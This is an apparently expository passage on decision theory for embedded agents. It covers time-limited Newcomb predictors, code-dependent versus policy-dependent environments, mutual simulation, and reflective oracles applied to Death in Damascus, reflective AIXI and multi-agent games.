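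Suppose an agent sees a picture of 20 black or white pixels, and the environment penalises agents that would press a button in response to at least one such picture. There are 1,048,576 pictures, and an environment limited to queries may have to try them all. An environment that reads the agent's code might find the answer much faster. Royer proves that if P = NP, reading allows a polynomial-time solution to a problem of this kind that queries can't solve in polynomial time. But Royer also describes a hypothetical setting where all programs can consult a certain extra source of information and reading has no such advantage. This suggests that the usual methods of proof can't settle whether reading has an advantage without that extra source.

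### Predictors with a time limit

Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's program for at most 1,000 steps. It fills the second box if the program picks only that box within the limit, and leaves it empty if the program picks both. The predictor also needs a rule for programs that haven't answered within 1,000 steps. Below, the fast programs answer in 10 steps, and the slow ones count to a million before answering.

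| Program | Payoff if running out of time means an empty box | Payoff if it means a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Slow, takes only the second box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Fast, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Slow, takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Under the first rule, the payoffs of two programs that both take only the second box differ by a million dollars because one of them counts before choosing. Under the second rule, the best program counts for longer than the predictor will run it, then takes both boxes. The environment is code-dependent under either rule, even though the predictor only runs the program.

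Royer proves that any predictor that reads the agent's code must ignore the policy if it treats behaviourally equal programs alike and its time limit doesn't depend on how long the agent's program runs. Suppose such a predictor responded differently to two policies. A program could then run the predictor on its own source code and follow whichever of the two policies calls for the response the predictor didn't give. The program takes longer to run than the predictor, but the predictor must still respond within its limit, and its response is wrong for the policy the program computes.

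A predictor that searches for proofs up to a certain length, like the length-limited FairBot, has the same weakness. It might handle the slow programs in the table, because a short proof can show that counting to a million ends and doesn't affect the choice. But it can't predict a program whose choice has no short proof, even if a simpler program with the same policy is easy to predict.

### Counting running time as output

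One can make such an environment policy-dependent by counting whatever it inspects as part of the agent's output, as Russell and Subramanian do with delays. If each output consists of an action and a number of steps, a fast program and a slow one have different policies even when they choose the same actions. Royer formalises this as a black box with a crank. One can ask what a program returns within k steps and get either its answer or "no answer yet".

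The same method works for other features. If an environment penalizes a program for its length, the output must include that length. If the environment compares an agent with a copy at half the learning rate, the output must include what the copy would do.

However, an agent that chooses the best policy must then choose its speed as well as its actions, which requires it to know how long its own reasoning will take. The agent also can't combine speeds and actions freely, since no program answers a hard question in ten steps. Expectimax assumes that every action is available after every history, so it might select a combination that no program can produce. The continuity theorem may fail for a similar reason. The same program can also have different outputs on two computers if one of them needs more steps.

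If the output included the program's entire text, every code-dependent environment would count as policy-dependent, but no two different programs would ever have the same policy. Adding as little as possible to the output makes more sense. For the predictor with a limit of 1,000 steps, the output only needs to record whether the program answered in time.

### When the agent and the environment simulate each other

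So far, only the environment has needed to predict anything. Suppose that the agent also runs the environment's program before it acts:

```
agent:         run the environment with this agent, then choose an action
environment:   run the agent in this environment, then choose a percept
```

Neither program gets past its first instruction, because each starts by running the other. A time limit or a small chance of stopping would end the chain, but a correct prediction still might not exist. If the agent does the opposite of what the environment predicts, every definite prediction is false. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that attempts to model both the players of a game and their environment as ordinary Turing machines fail for this kind of reason.

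Their solution uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A *reflective* oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program T, an input and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. In the definition used by Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, there must be a number q for each program and input such that:

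```
P(T outputs 1)  ≤  q  ≤  1 − P(T outputs 0)

p < q:   the oracle answers yes
p > q:   the oracle answers no
p = q:   the oracle may answer at random
```

If T always halts, q is the probability that T outputs 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

A contrary program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability q that it outputs 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so the program would always output 0 and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, so the program would always output 1 and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time.

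The same reasoning applies to Death in Damascus when the agent and Death each consult the oracle about the other. The agent chooses the city Death is less likely to visit, while Death goes wherever the agent is more likely to be. If Death favoured either city, the agent would be sure to choose the other, and Death would then be sure to go there too. The only consistent answer is that each goes to Damascus with probability 1/2, and choosing Damascus with that probability is also the agent's only ratifiable policy. The oracle makes separate random draws for the two, so the agent survives half the time.

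An environment that consults a reflective oracle can still be code-dependent in a narrow range of cases. A program that flips a fair coin has the same policy as the contrary program. When asked whether the contrary program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time. The definition allows it to always answer yes to the same question about the coin-flipping program. An environment that asks this question could therefore treat the two programs differently.

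Reflective oracles also solve a problem with AIXI, which can't consider environments that contain another AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) replaces AIXI's usual hypotheses with all the environments that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The best policy for an agent with these hypotheses is also computable with the oracle. The hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

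No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, though one can't tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a reflective version of AIXI therefore has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world.

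Kusum applies reflective oracles to pure prediction. The resulting predictor can learn a pattern in part of a sequence, such as every second bit repeating the one before, even if no program could generate the rest. The ordinary version of Solomonoff's predictor, on which AIXI is based, can fail to learn such patterns. Kusum also constructs a predictor for which anyone who could query its forecasts could compute every hypothesis in its class, without needing the predictor's program or the oracle.

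*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the approach to all computable games, including games whose rules the players don't know. But it acknowledges that it is hard to justify the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle. This assumption matters in the coordination game, where the players get nothing if they choose differently. Each player does best to choose whatever the oracle predicts the other will choose. One reflective oracle can predict that both will choose a, and another that both will choose b, and each is consistent when both players use it. But if each player uses a different one of these oracles, they choose different actions and get nothing.
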